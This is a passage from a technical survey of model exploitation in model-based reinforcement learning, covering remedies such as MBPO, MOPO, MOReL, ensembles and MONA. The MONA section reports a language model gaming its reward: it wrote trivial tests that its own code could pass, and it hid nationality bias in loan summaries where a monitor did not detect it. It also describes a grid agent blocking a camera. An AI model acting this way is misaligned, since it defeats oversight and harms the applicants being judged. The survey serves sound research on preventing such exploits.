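Across three trained versions of the model, the one with the largest one-step error reached 80 percent of the distant goals, the highest share, while the most accurate version reached 26 percent. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the main problem were model errors accumulating over the longer distance.

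*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) traced the failure to the planner's score. The planner planned only 25 steps ahead, whether the goal was near or far. When Singh ran the most accurate version of the learned model for 75 steps on recorded actions, its error was still only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

The score was the squared distance between the 192 numbers for the predicted state and those for the goal. It tracked real distance well only at close range. Beyond about 80 units the score barely changed with distance, and beyond about 120 it fell slightly as distance grew, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

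Singh then replaced the score and left the model unchanged. One replacement decoded the dot's position from the 192 numbers and measured the distance to the goal. For another, Singh trained a small network on pairs of images from the same recordings to estimate how many steps apart they were. With this network, the planner reached 98 percent of goals at both distances. The network's estimates also accounted for the wall, averaging 24 percent more steps between points in different rooms than between equally distant points in the same room.

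The original failure came from a misleading reward. The model predicted the movements well enough, but the planner was minimizing the wrong quantity. So a drop in success as the goal gets farther away doesn't prove that a planner is exploiting its model. The study also doesn't show that long imagined rollouts are safe, because it varied the distance to the goal but not the planner's horizon.

On the version of the model released by LeWorldModel's original authors, the two replacement scores came out in the reverse order:

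| Model version | One-step error | Original score | Decoded position | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's | 0.116 | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original authors' | 0.410 | 14% | 70% | 34% |

Each percentage is the share of 50 distant goals reached within 150 steps. Both replacements still did better than the original score, but the estimated number of steps now did much worse than the decoded position.

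Singh attributes this to the original version's less accurate predictions. The network that estimates distance from the goal had learned from real images, but the planner applied it to predicted states. Its average error was 3 percent higher on predicted states than on real ones with Singh's version, and 74 percent higher with the original. Including predicted states in the training data reduced the 74 percent to 11 percent, and the 34 percent in the table comes from the network trained this way. Since the search looks for predicted states with a low score, it may also have favoured those whose distance the network underestimated, although Singh did not test this.

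These results all come from one simple environment, with a single training run for each version of the model. The distant goals are also unusual, because nearly all the recordings long enough to contain one end with the data-collecting agent running out of time. But the comparison within each row is sound, since Singh used the same model and 50 goals and changed only the score.

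## Shortening what the planner or learner optimizes over

A designer who can't improve a model can still have the program use it to predict only a few steps ahead and estimate the rest of the return by other means. The remedies below differ mainly in how many steps they predict with the model and where they get the estimate of the later return.

### Short branches from real states

The method that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats four steps:

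1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program trains a model on this record.
3. It picks stored states at random and runs the current policy from each of them for *k* steps inside the model.
4. It updates the policy on these short imagined branches, typically 20 to 40 times for every real step.

A separate network estimates what follows after a branch ends. This value estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the discounted return the policy can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Each update moves it towards

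*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the policy would take there. Rewards pass back from state to state in this way, so the policy can learn a task of 1,000 steps from a model that never imagines more than a few at a time. (WoVR's restarts near the critical moment of a grasp also begin imagined practice from real states.)

Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far the true return can fall below the return estimated from branches. With an effective horizon *h* and a largest reward of 1, one version of it simplifies to

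2*h*(*h*γ^*k*·*c* + *km*).

Here *c* measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and *m* is the model's one-step error under the current policy. As branches get longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows. An extra step lowers the total only while γ^*k*·*c* is larger than *m*. The team's first, more cautious version assumed that the model's error rises by twice the change in the policy. Under that assumption an extra step never helps, so the best choice is not to use the model. In measurements, the error rose more slowly, especially when the model had more data, which justifies using the model for at least some steps.

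The team chose the actual branch lengths by experiment. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule started with single-step branches and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Keeping them at one step throughout preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step branches, but the policy learned less well from them. With 500-step branches, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what a similar learner without a model achieved in 3 million.

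The Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real task were highly correlated. Across the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would lead it to overestimate. Short branches may not fully explain these results, because MBPO's model was also an ensemble of several networks, a separate precaution against exploitation.

Short branches limit how far prediction errors can accumulate, but not how many steps the learner optimizes over. Suppose a learned model of the delivery cart wrongly predicts that a stationary cart starts moving when it puts down a parcel. One imagined step from a recorded state can then produce a moving cart. The value estimate already reflects, from real experience, that a moving cart can recover 7 units of charge by braking, so it now assigns putting down the parcel a value of at least 7γ. The policy can therefore learn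 the whole five-step exploit from single-step branches. In MBPO, the next real trial would expose the error because the cart would stay still, and the program would then retrain the model on that record. A learner that can't collect new data can't correct its model this way.

### Letting local accuracy set the length

The model stays accurate for more steps from some states than from others, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the branch length depend on the state. Its method, AdaMVE, uses the model only to improve the targets for the value estimate. A target with horizon *h* is the sum of *h* predicted rewards and the estimated value of the state the model has then reached. With *h* = 0, the target doesn't use the model's predictions.

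A second network learns how much error the model will accumulate over the next *h* steps. It learns in the same way as a value estimate, except that the distance between the predicted and the actual next state takes the place of the reward. AdaMVE then computes the targets for all horizons up to a maximum and averages them with weights proportional to

exp(−*E*(*s*, *h*)/τ),

where *E*(*s*, *h*) is the predicted error and τ controls how strongly errors count. With a maximum of five steps and a perfect model, all six horizons from 0 to 5 get equal weight, and the average is 2.5 steps. If every step adds an error as large as τ, the average drops to about 0.6.

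The clearest test was a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. Learning with a fixed horizon of five steps diverged. AdaMVE reduced the horizon to almost zero in the fourth room, kept it long elsewhere, and learned faster than a method without a model. It also did better than both alternatives at moving a simulated ball through mazes with a model trained in an open space, which predicted local motion well but had no walls in its training data.

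The advantage disappeared when the model was learning at the same time, because the error network couldn't adjust fast enough as the model changed. Xiao and colleagues recovered the advantage by training the model only on the half of each batch with the smallest predicted errors, which meant no longer trying to learn the difficult parts of the environment. In the same tests, the best fixed horizon was always one step.

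A more basic limitation is that the error network learns only from recorded transitions, so its predictions, like HaWMPO's estimates of hallucination, may fail on the unfamiliar states the optimizer reaches.

### Predicting several steps at once

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) avoids compounding errors by training a separate function for each number of steps. For example, the third function takes the real starting state and three actions, and predicts the state after all three. During a rollout, the policy still uses predicted states to choose its next actions, but the functions never take those states as input.

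In their analysis, an error made early by a one-step model counts again at every later step. Over *H* steps, the main term in the bound on value error is proportional to *H*(*H* − 1)/2 for a one-step model and to *H* − 1 for the multi-step model. With eight steps, these factors are 28 and 7. A second term, usually smaller, is the same for both. The multi-step model's advantage depends on its direct predictions not getting much worse as the action sequence gets longer.

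The experiments covered horizons of up to eight steps on three small control tasks, including Lunar Lander, with 100 runs for each comparison. The multi-step model was more accurate than a one-step model over long horizons, and policies trained with it did at least as well. Training eight functions takes eight times as much computation as training one, although the total running time never doubled.

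Neither the theory nor the tests cover a search for the model's errors. With four actions there are 65,536 sequences of eight, and a record of ordinary behaviour contains few of them from any given state. A planner can easily choose a sequence that was absent from the eighth function's training data, even if every action in it is common. Direct prediction removes compounding errors, but it can still be wrong about the kind of sequence that makes up a multi-step exploit.

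Of the three ideas, short branches have become the most standard. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes them as part of the procedure shared by methods that train policies from a fixed record. That procedure presets the branch length instead of adapting it to local errors. Some recent world models still partly use direct prediction. The models for the Wall task and for robot video predict the result of several actions at once, but they feed their output back in to predict the next block, so errors can still compound between blocks.

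### States at the edge of reach

Researchers who used short branches with a fixed dataset usually blamed model errors when training failed, and added penalties for uncertain predictions. Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. If model errors were the problem, performance should have improved.

The experiments used three simulated robots, with three sets of recordings for each. The table shows average scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance. MOBILE was the best earlier method, and RAVL is the paper's own method.

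| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 97.0 |

With perfect predictions, MOBILE's performance collapsed on Walker2d and two of the three Hopper data sets, but fell much less on HalfCheetah. When the model is exact, the uncertainty penalties in MOBILE and other methods of this type are zero, so the methods all reduce to the same procedure and should fail in the same way.

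This happens because of where the branches stop. If the delivery cart's recordings cover squares 0 to 5, the cart moves one square per step, and each branch lasts three steps, then the cart can reach square 8 only on the third and last step. The program uses the value of square 8 as a target when it updates square 7, but it never tries an action from square 8, so nothing corrects that value. If the network's estimate for square 8 is too high, say 50, square 7 also looks worth almost 50, and the policy heads for square 8. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimate for square 7 can also raise the one for square 8, and both can keep growing.

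Sims and colleagues reproduced this with a point moving on a plane. Full runs lasted 30 steps, but the branches lasted only 10. The estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the rewards and moved towards an arbitrary state at the edge. Inserting the correct values at edge states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

Model errors also seem unlikely to have caused the exploding values, given the size of the rewards. Estimated values rose above ten billion during training with a learned model. With a discount factor of 0.99, this would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards in the model averaged between 2 and 5 per step, slightly below or equal to the true ones.

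In these runs, the policy reaches a high estimated return through a series of ordinary moves, but its true return is lower. The fault is in the value estimate, so a better model won't fix it, even though the failure looks just like model exploitation. Anyone who blames a failure on model errors should therefore run the same procedure with the true dynamics if a simulator makes that possible.

Model errors could still do harm in other settings. The learned models in these benchmarks were very accurate over the one to five steps that the branches lasted, and Sims and colleagues expect model errors and the edge problem to occur together elsewhere. The edge problem should be milder in MBPO, because a policy that heads for an overrated state will often reach it in the real environment and record what follows. Sims and colleagues leave the effect on learners like MBPO to future work.

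RAVL keeps the short branches but trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate as the target. The networks tend to disagree most about states that none of them has trained on, so edge states receive low values. The method also works with learned models, where it scored about as well as MOBILE.

### Approval in place of later rewards

MBPO shortens the imagined run but keeps an estimate of later rewards. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the method of Farquhar and colleagues, removes later rewards from the optimization. An overseer, which may be a person or another program, judges instead how useful each action is likely to be. Training then favours the action with the highest

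*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still follow a long plan, provided the overseer recognizes each step as useful. But if an early action only sets up a later payoff that the overseer did not foresee, the payoff does not reinforce it. The overseer must give approval without seeing what the action led to.

The team tested MONA on misleading rewards, not on simulator errors. In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and another if the code passed them. After about 500 updates, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught it to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list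 and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

In the second environment, the same language model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The agent given ordinary training exceeded this by describing the same finances more negatively for one nationality, which a monitor did not detect. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The agent trained with MONA stayed near 0.4, and the same change made almost no difference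 to its performance.

A further check showed that this exploit became multi-step during training. At first, an untrained copy of the language model could use the biased summaries about as well as the trained agent could. Later, the agent made better decisions than the copy, which showed that its two steps had adapted to each other.

The third environment was the small grid in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. The agent is meant to push only one box into a hole, and the run ends if the camera detects a box going in. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimized. With good approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in only one box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. In a version that required up to three boxes to block the view, longer horizons remained safe.

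### What the overseer can and cannot supply

The grid also shows how much MONA depends on the overseer's foresight. The researchers computed perfect approval from a policy that already solved the task properly, then added random noise. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task reliably. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

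Approval that depends on outcomes can bring the exploit back. In the loan task, the team based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the language model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

The same problem would probably arise with a simulator bug. An overseer who understands the delivery cart has no reason to approve of stopping and putting down a parcel to gain charge, but one who runs the simulator to see what happens next will see the cart move again and approve. MONA can only help with simulator errors if the approval comes from a source that doesn't share those errors.

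With MONA, the agent also loses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. The agent can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If approval equals the return that an expert policy would earn after the action, MONA's policy is at least as good as the expert's, because it picks the best action at each step instead of copying the expert. In early 2025 the team advised against using MONA on then-current systems, since people could still detect and patch most misbehaviour.

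### Exploits that fit inside a short horizon

Shortening the horizon doesn't prevent exploits that are rewarded immediately. In the programming task, the agent could also write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, which MONA doesn't prevent because it takes a single step. Feldt's landing controllers are another example, and the launch off a wall in hide-and-seek probably is too.

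Many exploits that last for hundreds of steps also earn reward along the way. If each twitch of Karl Sims's swimmers added a little speed, a learner rewarded for speed could find the twitching with a horizon of a few movements. The same applies to Cheney's drifting robots. A short horizon works much better against an exploit like the delivery cart's, which uses up charge first and earns reward later.

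An agent may also complete a demanding or complicated setup for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent looking *M* steps ahead can still find an exploit longer than *M* steps if the setup itself earns a reward. The Q\*bert bug may be such a case, because the agent already earned points for finishing the first level, which was the setup.

Designers also choose how long each step is. A language model can write a whole program in one step, and that program can contain an elaborate exploit. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. With smaller steps, the overseer must make more judgements, and useful plans depend on approval more often.

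## Noise, model ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Besides shortening the horizon, which leaves the errors in place, designers can change the simulator or model so that behaviour relying on an error earns less reward. They can add noise, train on many versions at once, subtract reward where predictions are uncertain, or correct the predictions with new data.

### How much noise a robot simulator needs

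In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how noise in a simulator affects neural networks evolved to control the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They built the simulator from measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, including how much these fluctuated. They then evolved networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with the measured amount and five times with twice that amount.

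The team then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot. They marked each one out of ten for its behaviour in simulation and for how closely the real robot matched it:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

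The measured amount of noise gave the best average in every column. The scores are subjective and the individual runs overlap, but two of the failures show why the noise level matters.

One network from the noiseless simulator kept circling the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. It was blind on one side, which did no harm as long as every circuit was the same. Real turns vary a little, so the real robot drifted off its circuit and hit things. If each turn were off by a random 3 degrees, the heading would be off by about 13 degrees after 20 turns. This is close to a multi-step exploit, since each turn is ordinary and success depends on a long series of identical ones. Adding noise to the simulator removes the exploit because the circuit then fails there too.

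Too much simulated noise made a different exploit possible. One lamp-seeking network used a light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, neither sensor received quite enough light to drive its wheel forwards. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations sometimes lifted both readings over the threshold, and the robot advanced. The real robot's readings fluctuated less, so it jittered from side to side and occasionally backed away from the lamp.

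Designers therefore can't make a controller more reliable simply by adding more noise. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controllers also did worse in the real game when the temperature was set above its best value. Noise makes the search less efficient as well, because a candidate's score depends partly on luck. Jakobi and colleagues gave each network only two trials of 20 simulated seconds, and noted that more trials would make the scores more reliable but the runs longer.

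Noise works best against exploits that need precision. It would probably have done little against Sims's swimmers, which gained speed from fast twitching whether or not each twitch was exact.

### Training on many versions of a simulator

Domain randomization changes the simulator itself, rather than adding noise within a run. Ibarz and colleagues describe it as repeatedly drawing new simulator settings while the policy trains. These settings can include physical properties of the robot and its surroundings, as well as textures and lighting.

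Suppose an exploit earns 100 points in the 5 percent of simulator variants whose friction lies in a narrow range, and nothing in the rest. Ordinary walking earns 20 points in every variant. In a single simulator with friction in that range, the exploit beats walking by 100 points to 20. Across all the variants it averages only 5 points, so training favours walking.

A policy with a memory might still identify the variant it is in and use the exploit only where it works, which would average almost 24 points. The danger is limited, because on a real robot outside the range the policy would go back to walking.

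The delivery cart's exploit still works under randomization, because its simulator restores the wrong speed in every variant. If the charge used to accelerate varies between 8 and 12 units, and the charge recovered by braking varies between 5 and 9, the five-step sequence still gains 4 units on average, the same as before.

The designer has to choose a range that includes the real settings. Ibarz and colleagues warn, however, that more varied environments can lower a policy's performance, although a larger neural network often compensates. In the earlier example of slippery and rough floors, the cautious policy scored 6 points where a specialist would have scored 10.

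### Several models instead of one

A learned model has no friction setting to vary, but a program can train several networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same recordings, each from different random starting values. All of them fit the recordings, so they make similar predictions in situations similar to the recorded ones, but their predictions may differ in less familiar situations.

Suppose the recordings show the delivery cart at power settings 0, 1 and 2, with speeds of 0, 1 and 2. Three models fit these data perfectly:

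- Model A predicts a speed of *x* at power setting *x*.
- Model B predicts *x* + 0.1*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2).
- Model C predicts *x* − 0.1*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2).

The table shows their predictions, with the standard deviation as the measure of spread:

| Power | A | B | C | Average | Spread | Average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
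| 3 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 0.49 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 11.00 | −1.00 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.10 |

A planner that wants the highest speed and has only model B chooses power 5 and expects a speed of 11. Averaging the models lowers the predicted speed but doesn't change the choice. If the planner subtracts the spread from the average, it chooses power 3 from the four settings. If it subtracts three times the spread, it chooses power 2, the highest setting in the recordings. If the cart would in fact reach a speed of 3 at power 3, the planner misses an improvement by using the stronger penalty.

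The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which comes from limited data, from randomness in the environment. If an action's outcome is as random as a coin toss, well-trained models all predict even odds, so they agree even though nobody can predict the outcome.

### MOPO's penalty and MOReL's halt state

Two methods from 2020 turned this idea into ways of training a policy from a fixed set of recordings. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward *r* with

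*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

where *u* is the estimated error of the model's prediction for action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the penalized return in the model can't exceed the true return if *u* is never smaller than the actual error and λ is large enough. Under those conditions a policy gains nothing by exploiting the model.

The penalty weight λ may need to be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theory sets λ at 99, so a 1 percent chance of a wrong next state carries a penalty of almost a full point. The penalty is this large because a single wrong transition can lead to a state where the model predicts the highest reward forever, which is worth 99 points. Choosing a smaller λ to get a less cautious policy leaves room for such an exploit. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same false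 prediction is worth only 9 points, so a modest penalty gives better protection when the discount factor is lower.

Computing the model's actual error requires knowing the real dynamics, so MOPO estimates *u* from the variance that the learned model predicts. If this estimate is too low, the proof's guarantee no longer holds. On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control tasks, MOPO outperformed earlier methods, both those that use learned models and those that don't.

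*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies each combination of state and action as known or unknown. In practice, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a combination counts as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. An imagined run that reaches an unknown combination moves to a halt state, stays there permanently and receives a negative reward at every step. MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 pairings of task and data set, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

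The halt state stops a policy from taking one doubtful step to collect an endless false payoff, but it also rules out good plans that cross unfamiliar ground. MOReL's theory puts an upper limit on this loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the best real policy takes *T* steps before it does anything unknown, the corresponding term in the limit is 2γ^*T*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 73 points for *T* = 100 and 1.3 for *T* = 500, so the method may lose a lot of reward if the best policy leaves the familiar region early. Yu and colleagues' softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which they consider an advantage.

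The benchmark results do not clearly show that these methods prevented exploitation. Sims, Lu and colleagues found that methods of this type could collapse when the model was exact, which made the penalties zero. Part of the penalties' benefit may come from lowering the estimated value of states at the edge of reach.

Both methods also evaluate one transition at a time, which limits what they can do about many small errors. In the tree of plans from the section on horizons, every branch has an independent error of standard deviation *s*, so a penalty of λ*s* per step subtracts the same total from every plan of the same length. With four actions per step, λ = 1.67 is enough to stop the best plan's predicted return from being too high on average. But the ranking stays the same, so the planner still picks the plan whose errors raise its predicted return the most. A penalty can change the choice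 only if some plans are more uncertain than others.

### Penalties in recent world models

Researchers still use these penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different training algorithm and a robot world model, and applies the result to real robots.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced that set-up with its own model of a four-legged robot and varied the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between reward in the model and reward in the simulator, but it also lowered the task reward in the model. A narrower gap means that the model predicts reward more accurately, but the robot doesn't necessarily walk better.

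In video models, the benefit depends on how the program estimates uncertainty. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, compared ways of choosing an action from predicted videos, in tasks such as pushing a block towards a target. Their main model is small, with 28 million parameters. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is a random choice, and varied how many recordings departed from a default action:

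| Rule for choosing an action | 5% of recordings depart | 25% depart |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no penalty | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| One model, average minus a multiple of the spread | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Ten models, lower bound | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.178 | 0.107 |

Penalizing the spread of a single model's predictions made the decisions slightly worse. Kim and colleagues point out that generative models can be confident far from their data, which would explain this. The ten-model rule helped a little when varied recordings were scarce and made no difference when they were common. Their own method did better in both cases by checking how well the recordings covered the planner's choices. It could then give rare actions more weight in training and average more predictions before deciding. These tests used single-action plans, so they don't measure protection against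 multi-step exploits.

A penalty can also make a planner cautious about the wrong things. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot that had to cross an arena with fixed and moving obstacles. The planner scored 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, by their final distance from the goal plus an optional penalty. With no penalty, 26 percent of runs ended in a collision. Penalizing the ensemble's disagreement raised this to 30 percent, and a stronger penalty raised it to 34 percent.

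With 200 runs per setting, the increase could be partly due to chance, but the penalty clearly didn't make the robot safer. Wang explains that disagreement was high where the robot's next state was hard to predict, which was almost unrelated to how close it was to an obstacle. Penalizing closeness to obstacles, measured by the shortest predicted distance reading, cut collisions to 1 percent.

This is mainly a warning about the reward. Without the penalty, the planner's score included nothing about collisions, and uncertainty was a poor substitute. Wang limits the finding to tasks where the robot can't observe everything and costs change abruptly, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better on other tasks.

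### When every model makes the same mistake

The prediction error of each model in an ensemble has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If *b* is the shared part and *eᵢ* is the part that belongs to model *i*, then

error of model *i* = *b* + *eᵢ*.

The spread of the predictions depends only on the individual errors *eᵢ*, because the shared error *b* shifts every prediction equally. If the models have only the shared error, their predictions are identical and the penalty is zero. Training more models of the same kind doesn't expose the shared error.

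Suppose that in all the recordings, the delivery cart was already moving when it put a parcel down. Five networks could all learn that a cart is moving after it puts a parcel down. They would then all predict that a stationary cart starts to move when it does so. MOPO would subtract nothing, MOReL would count the step as known, and the five-step exploit would earn its full 4 units of charge. The ensemble fails for the same reason as domain randomization.

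Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a similar failure that develops over many steps. They studied the kind of model in Dreamer, a widely used family of methods that learn from images and predict a compressed description of the next state. They added five networks that each predicted this description, and measured how much the predictions differed. Then they used the model to imagine 50-step sequences in four simulated control tasks, and carried out the same actions in the tasks themselves.

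When a sequence started from an unfamiliar state, the five networks disagreed strongly at first. Within a few steps, their disagreement fell to the level seen for familiar states, even though the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The model also consistently predicted too much reward.

Berger and colleagues' explanation is that imagined sequences drift back towards states that resemble the training data. The networks agree there because they have learned what normally follows such states. Their next prediction may even be correct for the imagined state, but the real robot is in a different one. A penalty for disagreement would reduce the reward for the first few steps but not the false reward that comes later.

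The evidence for the drift comes from plots of a few sequences, and the team presents it as an observation rather than a firm conclusion. The mismatch between falling disagreement and growing error is much better supported, with 500 sequences for each setting. The cause of the excess reward is less certain. The team suggests that familiar states tend to be ones where a trained policy does well, but the policy had also trained inside the model and may have learned to exploit it.

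### Collecting data where the policy goes

If the model is wrong about what the current policy does, a real trial of that policy will usually show it. Ibarz and colleagues recommend alternating between collecting data and training the model, so that whenever a policy exploits the model, the program gathers more real experience and retrains. This works even when every model in an ensemble shares the error, because the predictions are compared with the real outcome. In WoVR, replacing some of the old recordings with new ones from the improved policy added 5 points to the success rate.

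Correcting one model error may only lead the next policy to exploit another. Suppose a policy can earn at most 10 points without exploiting errors, and the model contains four errors that would let it earn 30, 20, 12 and 9 points. The first policy exploits the 30-point error. After a trial and retraining, the next policy exploits the 20-point error, and the one after that the 12-point error. The fourth policy exploits no errors, because the remaining one would earn it only 9 points. If a policy could earn 25 points without exploiting errors, one round of trial and retraining would be enough.

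The program therefore needs to correct only the errors that allow a higher score than the best behaviour it can find without exploiting errors. But retraining a neural network to correct them also changes its predictions in other states, which can introduce new errors.

*PROWL* (2026) speeds up this process by training a policy to find a video model's errors. The policy has to stay close to recorded behaviour so that the errors it finds occur in plausible situations. The program retrains the model on these cases and keeps ranking them by how wrong the model still is and how much it is improving. Training can then move on from solved cases to the remaining failures.

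Kim and colleagues compared several places to collect new data for a simulated block-pushing task. In the original recordings, only 0.5 percent of actions departed from the default, and the planner's regret was 0.73. They added 300 recordings and retrained the model:

| Which actions to record | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| Those missing from the data | 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The model's favourite in each scene | 0.34 |
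| Those with the most uncertain predictions | 0.38 |
| More of the original behaviour | 0.38 |

Trying the action with the highest predicted reward and recording the result is the closest equivalent to collecting data with the current policy. This more than halved the regret and did better than trying the actions with the most uncertain predictions, but filling gaps in the data did better still. A likely reason is that each trial of the top-ranked action tests only the error the planner would currently exploit. The comparison covers a single round of data collection, so it doesn't test how the methods would compare after the planner had moved on to other errors.

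Mixing different kinds of recordings also seems to help. Hansen and Wang got their best planning score on unfamiliar tasks, 0.390, when they combined all the kinds they had, compared with 0.362 for expert or human play alone.

### Repairing the simulator's code

A hand-written simulator can't be retrained on new data. A failed trial shows that the physics engine is wrong, but a programmer still has to find the fault. A correct patch, however, applies everywhere. Once the delivery cart's simulator stops restoring the old speed, the exploit no longer works for any parcel on any square. A learned model retrained on one failed attempt may correct its prediction only for similar situations.

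A patch also leaves the rest of the code unchanged, so each repair should reduce the number of faults unless it adds a new one. The search can still move on to the next fault, as it did when the physicists patched their carbon model.

Finding a simulator's important faults can take a lot of work. After many experiments with legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that their simulator's main errors were an inaccurate motor model and a lack of delays between sensing and acting. Randomizing the friction would not have revealed these errors. Once they had modelled the motors and delays accurately, a real robot could use fast gaits learned entirely in simulation.

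The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | What it needs | What it costs | Exploits it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The real system's fluctuations | More trials per candidate | Those that need no precision |
| Domain randomization | A range that includes the real settings | Some performance, through caution | Bugs in every variant |
| Uncertainty penalty | An error estimate that is high where the model is wrong | Extra models; some good but unfamiliar behaviour | Shared errors; false payoffs larger than the penalty |
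| Halt state | A threshold for "unknown" | Every plan with an unknown step | Shared errors; many small errors below the threshold |
| New real data | Trials of the current policy | Real failures and retraining | Errors the policy hasn't reached yet |
| Code patch | The cause of the fault | Programmers' time, sometimes slower simulation | Faults nobody has found |

New data and patches can remove an error, while the other four methods only reduce the reward for exploiting it. In the friction example, an exploit that earns 100 points but works in only 5 percent of variants averages 5 points, which is less than walking earns. If a longer run let the exploit earn 500 points, it would average 25 and beat walking.
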